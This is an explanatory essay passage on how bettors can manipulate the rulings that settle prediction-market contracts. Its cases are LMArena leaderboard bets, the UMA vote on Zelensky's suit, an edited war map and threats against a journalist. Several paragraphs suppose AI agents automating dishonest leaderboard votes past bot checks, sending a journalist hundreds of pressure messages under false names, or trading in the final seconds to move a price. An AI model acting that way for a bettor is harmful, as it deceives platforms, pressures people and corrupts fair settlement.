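Polymarket runs contracts on which company will have the highest-scoring model on LMArena's text leaderboard at a stated time, usually the end of a month. Each share pays $1 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The most popular contracts have attracted millions of dollars in trading. Bettors can also vote on LMArena, so they could influence the outcome of their own bets.

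Suppose a trader holds 100,000 shares in the second-place company, and dishonest votes would raise its chance of finishing first from 20% to 30%. Those votes would be worth $10,000 to the trader. If it takes 1,000 votes, each is worth $10, far more than it costs to cast. If it takes 100,000, each is worth ten cents, and the plan is profitable only if somebody can automate the voting and evade the site's checks. An AI agent that can use a web browser lowers the cost of casting votes this way, so checks designed to stop simple bots may not be enough.

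AI companies have more to gain from a model's high rank than most bettors do, because it brings them customers and investors, so an attempt to raise a model's rank would not prove that anyone had bet on it. There appears to be no published case of bettors rigging LMArena votes to win a contract, and the academic results show only that doing so could be profitable.

### Rulings that bettors could affect

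In public betting markets on other subjects, people have bet on rulings that they or others could influence. In 2025, traders bought and sold more than $200 million of Polymarket contracts on whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. The contract was supposed to follow a consensus of credible reporting, so both sides claimed to have won.

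Polymarket sends such disputes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who vote in proportion to their holdings. They decided that Zelensky had not worn a suit. UMA holders can bet on the contracts they judge, as the reporters on Augur could, and they lose some of their holdings if they vote with the minority. A voter may therefore have reason to choose the answer they expect to win, or the one they bet on, over the one they believe. Losing bettors accused large holders of voting for profit. The result doesn't prove this, because the outfit was ambiguous enough for honest voters to disagree.

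The edited map involved more direct interference. In November 2025, a Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. The answer depended on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. Around the deadline, the map briefly showed a Russian advance at the location that decided the contract. The institute acknowledged that the edit was unauthorised. The timing strongly suggests a connection with the bet, but it doesn't establish who made the edit or whether they had money on the result.

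A foundation could face the same problem if its bets settled on a spreadsheet of panel scores. Secret jurors and a random sample would not help if one employee could change a number just before payment. The foundation could protect itself by keeping a permanent record of every change and waiting a few days before paying, so that jurors can confirm their scores.

Bettors can also pressure a person whose words settle a contract. In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. A Polymarket contract depended on whether a missile had struck Israel that day, and interceptions did not count. Fabian wrote that bettors pressed him to say instead that only fragments of an intercepted missile had landed, and that some threatened to kill him, but he refused to change the report.

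Fabian had never agreed to judge a bet. The people who wrote the contract made his reporting valuable to strangers, and unlike a juror, he could not step down. Of the three cases, his is the clearest evidence of motive, because the people who contacted him wanted him to change a specific fact that affected a payout. His case also shows that hiding the official judges is not enough if the verdict relies on somebody else's published work.

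There is no public evidence that AI agents took part in any of these three disputes. The disputes show what people will do when a ruling is worth money, and an AI agent working for a bettor would face the same incentive. It could also send a journalist hundreds of plausible messages at little cost, each with a different name and argument, so one angry bettor might be able to run a campaign that now takes a group.

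Contracts that settle on a price don't need a human judge, but traders still have an incentive to manipulate the result. Polymarket's bets on whether bitcoin will rise or fall over five minutes are open to the settlement manipulation described earlier. Suppose the price is almost exactly at the starting level with a few seconds left. A trader with 100,000 shares who loses $500 on a quick purchase of bitcoin, but raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points, gains $9,500 on average. This has to happen within seconds, so software would be much better at it than people.
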